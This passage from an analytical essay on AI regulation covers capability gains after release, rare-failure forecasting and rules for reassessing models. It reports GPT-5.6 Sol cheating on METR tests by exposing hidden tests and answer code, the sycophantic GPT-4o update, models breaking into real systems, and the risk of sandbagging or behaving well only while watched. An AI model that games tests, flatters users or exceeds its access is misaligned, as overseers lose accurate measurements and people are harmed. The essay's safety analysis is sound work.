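The individual figures are unreliable. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took most results from the papers that introduced each technique, whose authors had reason to choose tests that favoured it. A CEG can also be high because larger models barely do better on a test, which makes any improvement look equivalent to a huge amount of training. One of their calculations gave a CEG of 1,200,000 for a maths model, and they concede that some of these estimates seem implausible. The measure has no meaning for tasks that a model cannot attempt at all without tools.

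They conclude, more cautiously, that a cheap enhancement can sometimes improve performance on a particular task as much as 10 or 100 times the training compute would. Even that is a problem for a gate based on training compute. Suppose a regulator requires permission for runs above 10^26 operations, and a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25. An enhancement equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute could make it perform, on some tasks, like a model trained with twice the threshold.

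The run-time costs in the table are also less of an obstacle for somebody who needs only one answer than for a company with millions of users. That person might be willing to pay 80 times as much for the answer, especially when the alternative is to train a better model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4.

Goemans and colleagues cite this work as evidence that asset gain could be large, saying that specialised data can help as much as a thousandfold increase in training. This is fairly weak support, and nobody has published a good measurement of asset gain. The figure is probably for a model that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers, for which one calculation gave a CEG of 1,700 on a hard maths test. That calculation used the same kind of extrapolation that produced the implausible number, and a direct comparison between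 models shows only that the CEG was above 67. The model was also fine-tuned on scientific papers rather than classified data.

### More attempts and longer reasoning

Within limits, a developer or user can substitute run-time computation for training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares two models on difficult science questions. The model with a tenth of the training compute could match the other's score, but it needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million instead of about 111,000). Past a certain point, extra tokens stopped helping. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also reports that scores typically level off as models reason for longer.

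Repeated attempts work differently. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Repeated attempts can make a rare success likely, but they help little with a problem that the model has almost no chance of solving. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. If the chance on each attempt is 0.001%, even 300 attempts give only 0.3%.

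Run-time computation also helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked, and can often try again at little expense. A novice who follows a hundred sets of laboratory instructions must spend time and materials on each, and may not know why they failed. So cheap run-time computation probably increases the risk of computer intrusion more than the risk of biological weapons.

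Mathematics is convenient for studying this because a computer can check a formal proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose the conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none.

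An accidental overspend gives some evidence about the effect of a larger budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that ran to the limit therefore cost roughly $550 instead of $300. In that run, Astra settled a third conjecture at a cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of its official score. The conjecture dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. One extra success is weak evidence, and Astra might have used its budget differently if it had been told the true amount, but the model and the scaffold were the same throughout.

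Adamczewski and Bloom then made many more attempts with Astra, and the total rose to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. They also varied the scaffold and tried some conjectures more often than others, so the results don't isolate the effect of the larger budget.

| Conjecture (number in the Erdős collection) | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
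|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, two to five on each, and every attempt failed. This is roughly what the formula predicts if Astra had a good chance of success on a few conjectures, a moderate chance on a few more, and very little on most. Someone who tested Astra only once on each conjecture could easily have missed numbers 548 and 571.

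The scaffold may have contributed very little. It let Astra delegate work to other agents, keep a long-term memory and search 476,000 mathematics papers. In related tests on other open conjectures, neither the richer scaffold nor the library of papers made any difference compared with a simple agent. Adamczewski and Bloom kept both in case future models could use them better.

### One model in two scaffolds

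The scaffold made a very large difference in another test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the aim by experimenting. Humans can solve all of the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried Astra in two harnesses, a common name for scaffolds used in testing.

The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and when the history grows too long, it condenses the history instead of cutting it off, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

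| Reasoning effort | Score with Standard harness | Score with Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in the other. The weights were identical, so the harness accounts for the difference of about 36 points. People usually quote the best score from each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but Astra achieved those at different levels of reasoning effort.

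The better result also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000 for the maximum-effort run. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did far better with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. A regulator watching only for unusually heavy computing use would have missed this improvement, because it reduced the computing power needed.

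OpenAI had already reported a similar result for an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when staff turned on retained reasoning and compaction, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Without these settings, the model lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work the game out again. It also lost access to its earliest moves as the history grew. OpenAI ran this test itself and would prefer a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra make its explanation more credible.

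Whether this counts as a gain is debatable. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and uses the same settings in ChatGPT, so one could equally say that the standard harness handicaps them. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness, which lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions. But such a test may be a poor guide to danger, because a safety tester needs to know what the model can do in the best set-up an attacker could reasonably build.

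The result may not carry over to more dangerous tasks, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and reward a player who remembers what it has learned. Memory probably matters in a long computer intrusion too, but the same two settings may make less difference there.

### Tools and what a model can affect

Tools can help a model reach the right answer, as a calculator does, or let it act on that answer, as an email account, a company's cloud credentials or a laboratory robot does. People often confuse these two effects. Some tools have both. A web browser, for example, can look up facts and submit forms.

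*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists access separately from capability among the factors that determine how much harm an AI system could do. The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements, but two sets of tests show why the distinction is useful. In the Erdős tests, Astra disproved a conjecture that had been open for about 95 years. It had full control of a virtual computer, but without a network connection it could not reach any other system. The Claude models in Anthropic's misconfigured tests were probably weaker at mathematics, yet they broke into the systems of real organisations because their machines were connected to the internet.

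Researchers were already giving models this kind of access in 2023. Davidson and colleagues describe a system built on GPT-4 that could search the web, write code for a liquid-handling robot and carry out a chemical synthesis given only the name of the substance. Another agent looked up a person online and drafted a personalized phishing email, although it made several serious mistakes. GPT-4 alone could have explained some of the chemistry or written a generic email, but the tools let it gather the information it needed and, in the chemical case, do part of the physical work.

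A regulator could attach hold points to new grants of access inside an AI company, but could hardly do so for a gradual increase in run-time computation. After release, users decide what to connect the model to. A developer that offers the model as a service can choose the built-in tools, but customers can write software that passes the model's output to their own tools. The developer sees the requests and answers but may not know what the software does next.

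In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used one of its closed models in what it described as the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Goemans and colleagues cite the campaign as an example of systems gain because the attackers, a Chinese state-sponsored group, built a complex scaffold using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with its models. The group did not need to steal or retrain a model.

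The campaign is good evidence that capable attackers will build such scaffolds, but it can't show how much the scaffold helped them. State-sponsored groups were breaking into computers before language models existed, and this one might have succeeded against some of the same targets without AI. To measure the scaffold's effect, someone would have to compare how similar attackers do against similar targets with no model, with the model alone and with the full scaffold.

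The same is true of tests that use only one set-up. If an agent with live internet access breaks into a system in some of its runs, the tester learns that this combination of model, scaffold, budget and access can do it, but not which of these the break-in depended on, or whether the agent would have failed without the internet. ARC Prize's games matter far less than espionage, but it ran the same model in both harnesses, so its results are much better evidence of a scaffold's effect.

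### Does the underlying model still set the limit?

The main objection to worrying about these gains is that a scaffold can only bring out what the underlying model makes possible. If so, regulators should focus on new models. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known demonstrations of systems gain, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier.

The Erdős results support this objection. The other four models had the same scaffold and nominally the same budget as Astra, but settled none of the problems. In the formula for repeated attempts, p depends largely on the model, and increasing n helps little when p is close to zero. Davidson and colleagues also found that larger models often benefit more from enhancements than smaller ones, which suggests that a good scaffold adds to a good model more than it replaces one.

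A new model can also quickly surpass what an older model achieved with a scaffold. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the ARC-AGI-3 public games with OpenAI's preferred settings. It scored 13.3% without them. In September, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness on a different, semi-private set of games. These games were probably no easier than the public ones, since Sol's official score on them was only 7.8%.

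TNW warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did, because the comparison attributes the whole difference to the new model. Moving from Sol to Astra with the standard harness added about 55 points, and changing Astra's harness then added about 36. Changing the harness first would probably give a different split, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks solutions to the 68 Erdős conjectures, listed 17 as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI had released that month. Attempts with Astra, which cost over $220,000, had produced five. Newer work again seems to have achieved more than extra spending on an existing model could, but OpenAI may also have used far more run-time computation. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI complained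 in September that AI companies had disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive mathematical results. Without that information, outsiders cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the budget.

Some evidence points the other way. In Davidson and colleagues' review, an agent built on GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 with simple prompts on a programming test, even though GPT-4 had probably taken about ten times as much computing power to train. Goemans and colleagues report that a technique for combining many attempts let a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

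Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Strands' harness raised Claude Opus 5's score to 99.95%, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. If this is right, a better harness let an older model match Astra's score. But Strands is advertising its own open-source toolkit for building agents, and anyone can study the public games while designing a harness. The claim needs an independent test on games that the harness's designers have not seen.

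Scaffolds can therefore sometimes make up for about a generation of model progress on a particular task, but there is little sign that they can do so on tasks in general. The objection is mostly right about the world's most capable systems, which will usually combine the newest model with a good scaffold.

Goemans and colleagues reply that less capable systems matter too. As cheaper and more widely available systems improve, more people become able to do serious harm, even if the most capable system remains out of their reach. Very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but many more can spend a few hundred dollars on run-time computation or copy a scaffold from the internet. Once someone publishes a successful design, it spreads freely, and people can combine it with open weights that have no working safeguards.

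This reply is partly convincing, because an ability becomes dangerous when it is good enough to do harm, and it remains dangerous even when a newer model has a better version. But the reply does not show that cheap systems have already reached that level in biology or hacking. Defenders can use the same scaffolds, often with better models and legitimate access to the systems they protect. Some scaffolds take expertise to build, though Goemans and colleagues point to groups with modest resources that have built good ones for finding software flaws.

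An old model that becomes dangerous because of a new scaffold is hard for a regulator to handle. If a third party publishes a better way of using last year's open-weight model, the regulator has no application to refuse. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even if the model's own capabilities stay the same.

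A developer could leave a margin for this, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, but it is hard to know how large to make it. Goemans and colleagues think inference gains are the most promising to forecast, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between run-time computation and performance. Scaffolds are less predictable. In one of the cases above, a richer scaffold added nothing, and in another it added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. Nobody can yet calculate how much the best scaffold eventually built for a model will add to its performance.

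## What users discover after release

Some of what people do with a released model was already possible on the day of release, but nobody had tried it. If a regulator learns of a dangerous ability a year later and the weights contained it all along, the review before release came at the right stage but had too little evidence, and better tests might have changed the decision. No test of the model as it stood at release could have found an ability that outsiders added later.

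Some reactor hazards are present from the start, like the flawed control rods at Chernobyl, while others develop only as the reactor runs, like the energy that built up in the graphite at Windscale. These two kinds of hazard are harder to tell apart in a language model, because nobody can read a full list of its abilities from its weights. Lee and colleagues point out that a traditional safety case relies on engineers analysing in advance how a system could fail. AI developers discover what a model can do by experimenting on it after training, and users continue to experiment after release.

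### Reasoning step by step

The best-known example involves GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. The model failed at most simple multiplication problems. According to Gwern, a writer who has followed the model's users closely, some of them found a way round this in July 2020. They included players of AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game built on the model. GPT-3 could often reach the answer if they invented a conversation in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. Finding prompts that worked took persistence, and a contributor to an early forum discussion, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, had almost quit several times.

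Researchers published measurements much later, in January 2022. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that eight worked examples were enough for the largest PaLM model to set a record on a test of school maths. It beat a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task and paired with a program that checked its answers.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then showed that five words could produce much of the improvement. They added "Let's think step by step" to each question they put to an OpenAI model already available to customers, without changing its weights. They also tried two ways of asking for the final answer, one tailored to each test and one that began "The answer is". The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the five words.

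| Test | Tailored answer prompt | "The answer is" |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic problems) | 17.7 → 78.7 | 22.7 → 79.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 10.4 → 40.7 | 12.5 → 40.5 |
| StrategyQA (general reasoning) | 12.7 → 54.8 | 54.3 → 52.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8 → 64.6 | 72.6 → 64.0 |

The gains in arithmetic are large with either wording of the prompt. On StrategyQA, the apparent gain disappears with the plainer wording, so the model could already answer many of the questions and the tailored prompt had hidden this. A tester who used only the tailored prompt would have badly underestimated the model, largely because of the prompt's wording rather than the model's reasoning.

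Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that 19 months passed between the GPT-3 paper and the paper by Wei and colleagues. He suggests that people may not be able to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before release. Gwern's account is less discouraging, because hobbyists found chain-of-thought prompting within weeks of getting access. OpenAI might have found it too if it had let more of them experiment before release. But a regulator would have needed somebody to measure the effect and report it, which took another year and a half. The 2022 scores also come from newer models, so they don't show exactly how much the original GPT-3 could do.

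### Where the distinction blurs

A five-word prompt adds almost nothing to a model, so it is natural to say that the ability was already there. A scaffold with tools and a long-term memory adds much more, but it still depends on abilities in the weights. Goemans and colleagues call it an "elicitation failure" when a developer fails to bring out what its model can do. If an outsider finds a much better prompt, both "elicitation failure" and "systems gain" fit. Fine-tuning can also either expose an ability or add one.

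One practical way to tell a latent ability from an added one is to ask whether a competent tester could have found it with the methods and money reasonably available at release. By this standard, step-by-step reasoning was latent in GPT-3. So was the ability behind the higher ARC-AGI-3 score that GPT-5.6 Sol reached with two extra settings, since OpenAI already used those settings in ChatGPT. An ability that depends on a tool invented a year later counts as added. The distinction is sometimes a matter of degree, particularly when an ability appears only after someone spends a great deal of money on repeated attempts.

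Goemans and colleagues warn that some hazards come from many copies of a model being in use at once. For example, AI agents in financial markets could set off one another's mistakes. In such a case, no user has added anything to the model, but nobody could find the problem by testing one copy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can also find faults in a model's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. After widespread complaints that it was supporting delusions, OpenAI withdrew the update, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

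OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see a problem with the model's behavior, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

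The update had passed OpenAI's pre-release checks. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy, and user approval is a poor way to detect it because people may like an overly agreeable model. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

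The fault was therefore in the weights at release, and OpenAI had some evidence of it. How much harm it could do depended partly on how people used the model. OpenAI says people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year before. Flattery matters more to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. The risk from a fault can therefore rise as people's habits change, even if the model stays the same.

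Outsiders found other faults in 2026, such as guardrails that hindered Hugging Face's investigators. Users also regularly find ways to bypass the safeguards of released models.

### Why rare behaviour appears after release

Sycophancy was common enough for users to notice within days. Testers can miss a rarer fault even when they test for the right thing, because they make far fewer queries than the public does. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts the thousands of examples in a typical evaluation with the billions of queries a widely used model may process each day.

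If a model gives a certain harmful answer to one in ten million queries on average, and the queries are independent, the chance of seeing that answer at least once in n queries is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^n.

| Number of queries | Expected number of cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 100 | Practically certain |

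Suppose a model gives a harmful answer about once in 10 million queries. A developer that runs 100,000 tests has about a 99% chance of missing the fault, but a billion queries from the public will produce about 100 harmful answers. Even if a tester sees no harmful answers in 100,000 queries, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, a billion queries would produce about 30,000 harmful answers.

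Whether 100 cases matter depends on what they are. Rude replies would do little harm, but working recipes for a nerve agent would be much worse, especially because someone who wants a recipe will keep asking until one appears.

Direct testing could never demonstrate the level of safety that some people have in mind. In the illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the risk is unacceptable if the model's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. If the danger came from single answers and the model gave a billion of them a year, the chance per answer would have to be below one in 10^16. To show this by testing alone, a developer would need about 3 × 10^16 tests without a failure. In the safety case, the developer instead argues that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm even if it tries, so the case depends on how well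 the developer has measured that ability.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to get more information from each test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models. A tester who asks a question once learns only whether that answer was harmful. The tester can learn how often the question produces a harmful answer, such as once in 1,000 tries, by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to words. Jones and colleagues call this rate the elicitation probability.

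Most questions have a very low elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. If p(n) is the probability that the most dangerous 1 in n questions reach or exceed, they found that it roughly follows this rule when n is large:

−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

The researchers estimate the positive constants C and k from the ten most dangerous questions in a small test set. Each time n grows tenfold, −log p(n) shrinks by the same proportion. In the invented example below, which uses base-10 logarithms, it shrinks by a third each time.

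| Most dangerous questions | −log p | Chance of a harmful answer | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.33 | 5% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 0.59 | 26% | Forecast |

In this example, none of a tester's 1,000 questions works more than about 1% of the time, but the tester can predict that users will eventually find questions that work far more often.

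To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then tried to predict, from a small sample, the most dangerous question in a much larger one. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of models and sample sizes, the figure was 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

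Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for key information in them. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the most dangerous question would work on more than half of attempts.

Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to distinguish a fault that will probably never appear from one that will appear every day, but it is too coarse for a regulator to determine whether a risk is just above or below a limit.

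The method has larger limits too. Jones and colleagues forecast over at most three orders of magnitude, such as from 100 questions to 100,000. A forecast from 1,000 tests to a billion queries would span six. They think the method would extend that far, but checking it would be prohibitively expensive. They also drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source. In real use, attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. *Predicting rare LLM failures* adds that the pattern may reflect how harmful the prompts in a particular collection are more than how the model's answers vary in a given situation. If so, a developer would have to fit the curve again for each new kind of user.

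Other researchers are trying to find rare failures with fewer tests. One approach, importance sampling, makes rare outcomes more common in the sample and then corrects for this mathematically. The same post cites a study in which this method cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20. For a fault that occurs once in ten million queries, that would reduce 30 million tests to between 1.5 and 3 million, still far more than most evaluations include.

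### Why tests can understate ability

More queries do not help if the tester asks in the wrong way. Weak elicitation hid arithmetic in GPT-3 and much of the puzzle-solving skill in GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Goemans and colleagues say that a model's performance depends strongly on finding the best scaffold, which its developer may not find before release. A low score therefore shows that the testers failed to get a good result from the model, but not that nobody can.

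A different problem arises when people disagree about what counts as a success. METR (2026) tried in June to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. This is the length of task, in the time it would take a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same basic scaffold. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts:

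| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on OpenAI's other test results and the general trend. This judgement is reasonable, but it does not give a regulator a number to compare with a threshold.

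The best way to score cheating depends on what the regulator wants to know. The lowest figure suits an employer who wants honest work, but it may understate the model's ability, since Sol might have solved some of the same tasks properly if it had not found a shortcut. For somebody worried about hacking, finding and exploiting flaws in a test environment is itself a relevant skill. A few weeks later, Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to a test. The cheating was the most useful warning in METR's results, and anyone who read only the 11.3-hour figure would have missed it.

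Models can also recognise that they are being tested. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation and its environment. A model that does this could hide an ability by deliberately performing badly, or hide a bad tendency by behaving well only while watched. METR did not report that Sol did either. Recognising a test does not necessarily make a model look safer. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, Claude's instructions stated that everything was simulated, which may have made some of the models more willing to attack.

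METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Either a safe model or a deceptive one could produce a clean test result. METR says outsiders cannot tell which they have with a traditional test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

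### The comparison with medicines

Drug regulators have long approved products on limited evidence. Most of the main trials behind US approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people has less than a 10% chance of including even one case. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will have the side effect.

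Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, measured how often serious safety concerns emerge after drugs are approved. They took all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications.

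Such events occurred 123 times and affected 71 of the products, or 32%. Only three were withdrawals, while 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety communications. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Events were about twice as frequent among drugs approved through the FDA's accelerated pathway, and nearly four times as frequent among psychiatric drugs.

The proportion depends heavily on the definition. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), but that count includes ordinary additions to label warnings. Downing and colleagues' narrower definition would reduce the number to at most 12.

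A longer study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), found a somewhat lower rate, with safety actions for 130 of 560 products approved from 2001 to 2019, or 23%. After a 2007 law gave the FDA stronger powers to monitor drugs, the median delay fell from 3.1 years to 1.8 among products with a safety action within five years of approval. This is consistent with faster detection, but after adjusting for differences between the products, the study found no statistically significant change in the time to a first action overall.

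Medicines show how new hazards can emerge from a product that has not changed, which the nuclear comparison mostly does not. Many of the hazards in an operating reactor grow as the plant ages or arise when its operators change something. A pill sold five years after approval is chemically the same as the pill in the trial, but the number of people taking it, how long they take it, and their other illnesses and medicines change. A model is in a similar position when its weights stay fixed while millions of people find new uses for it. Fukushima is the nearest nuclear equivalent, because knowledge of the risk changed more than the plant did.

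Even a well-established drug regulator that demands controlled trials learns something important about roughly a quarter to a third of new products after approving them. In most cases, the new information changed the advice to doctors but did not lead to the product's removal. An AI regulator should expect to miss things too, and a late discovery would not prove that the gate was useless or that the original decision was wrong.

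A delay of 4.2 years would be longer than the useful life of most AI models, although copies of open-weight models could still be in use. OpenAI found the fault in its GPT-4o update and reversed the update within days, because the fault affected many conversations and the company controlled the model. A rare fault might take much longer to find.

Drug side effects tend to appear one patient at a time, and the first cases can warn doctors before many more people are hurt. A single misuse of an AI model, however, could do great harm. Patients and doctors also have good reason to report a side effect, but someone who discovers that a model can help with an attack may keep quiet and use it again.

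## Rules for changes between gates

Drug regulators go on collecting evidence about a medicine after they approve it. AI developers and regulators can do the same for a model that has passed a gate, using six main devices:

- a safety margin, which means strengthening safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, so that there is room for later gains
- repeat tests at set intervals
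- triggers, meaning named events that require a new assessment straight away
- control of modifications, so that anyone who wants to change the model has to justify the change first, as a nuclear licensee does
- monitoring of what people do with the model
- the power to restrict the model or withdraw it

Company policies and new laws already contain versions of all six, but few of them oblige anybody to stop.

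### How long a margin lasts

A margin buys time, and how much time depends on how fast the model improves in other people's hands. Suppose a test shows that a model would have to become M times as capable to reach a capability threshold. Suppose also that scaffolds, tools and other post-release gains multiply its effective ability by g each year. After t years its ability has grown by a factor of g^t, so it reaches the threshold when g^t = M. The next test is therefore due within:

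t = ln M / ln g years

Both numbers have to be in the same unit, such as the training compute that would produce an equal improvement. As an illustration, the table gives the result in months for some invented values.

| Yearly growth in ability (g) | Margin of 2 | Margin of 4 | Margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 24 months | 40 months |
| 3 times | 8 months | 15 months | 25 months |
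| 10 times | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 30 times | 2 months | 5 months | 8 months |

With a margin of 4, the next test is due in about 15 months if ability triples each year, and in about 7 if it grows tenfold. These are the latest possible dates, because the developer also needs time to run the test and strengthen its safeguards. If that takes three months, the 7 months shrink to 4. If the first testers elicited only half of the model's ability, an apparent margin of 4 is really 2, and the model reaches the threshold in half the time.

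Nobody knows g well. Davidson and colleagues' estimates for individual techniques ranged from no gain to more than a hundredfold, depending on the task. These were one-off measurements, and nobody has a reliable figure for how many such techniques will appear in a year. Goemans and colleagues favour more work on forecasting but concede that developers cannot yet base safety decisions on forecasts.

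Anthropic has tried to follow a rule of this kind. Its original policy called for a sixfold buffer below each threshold and new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as well as raw computing power) or every three months. In its account of the first year, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days late. In one subject, it did not design the tests to establish the buffer, because its methods could not predict the buffer with any confidence. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, that researchers had published about two years earlier. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was minimal in every case.

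In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between tests to six months, because the shorter one had led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. It also dropped the fixed buffer. By the formula above, a sixfold margin with a test every six months would cover growth of up to 36-fold a year, so steady growth was probably not the main danger.

A sudden gain is more dangerous than a steady one, and the formula doesn't account for it. If somebody publishes a scaffold that makes a model ten times as capable at some task, a fourfold margin disappears that day, no matter when the next test is due. Because g is a yearly average, it is the same for a model that gains nothing for 11 months and then improves tenfold as for one that improves tenfold steadily over the year.

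Sudden changes during training raise the same problem. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that a threefold increase, or less, could therefore change how dangerous a model is. This favoured OpenAI's first framework, which, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, called for tests at least once per doubling of effective compute. More frequent tests make a jump less likely to go unnoticed for long, but they can't give warning of it.

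### Noticing a change and acting on it

A trigger can deal with a sudden gain if somebody notices the gain. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers reassess their released models whenever a new technique appears. Developers could find new techniques by watching AI agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites, social media and new research papers. They could also share information about attackers with one another.

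A public trigger would have worked for step-by-step prompting, which users discussed openly, but it would not work for a group that keeps its scaffold secret, as a state-sponsored hacking team would. The developer is more likely to spot such a group by monitoring its own usage records. A developer that runs its own service can use both monitoring and public triggers.

Control of modifications suits changes that somebody decides to make, such as a new tool or a fine-tuning job, but it would work much less well for a model that keeps learning while people use it. Developers don't generally sell such models yet, partly because a model that learns new tasks this way tends to get worse at old ones. Goemans and colleagues warn that if developers solve this problem, a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour, by accident or because users fed it harmful data. With no single modification to approve,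 the developer would have to save the model at intervals and test each version.

All of this is useful only if someone can act on the findings. A nuclear regulator can order a plant to shut down, but nobody outside OpenAI could have made the company withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### What companies have promised

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted largely from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%.

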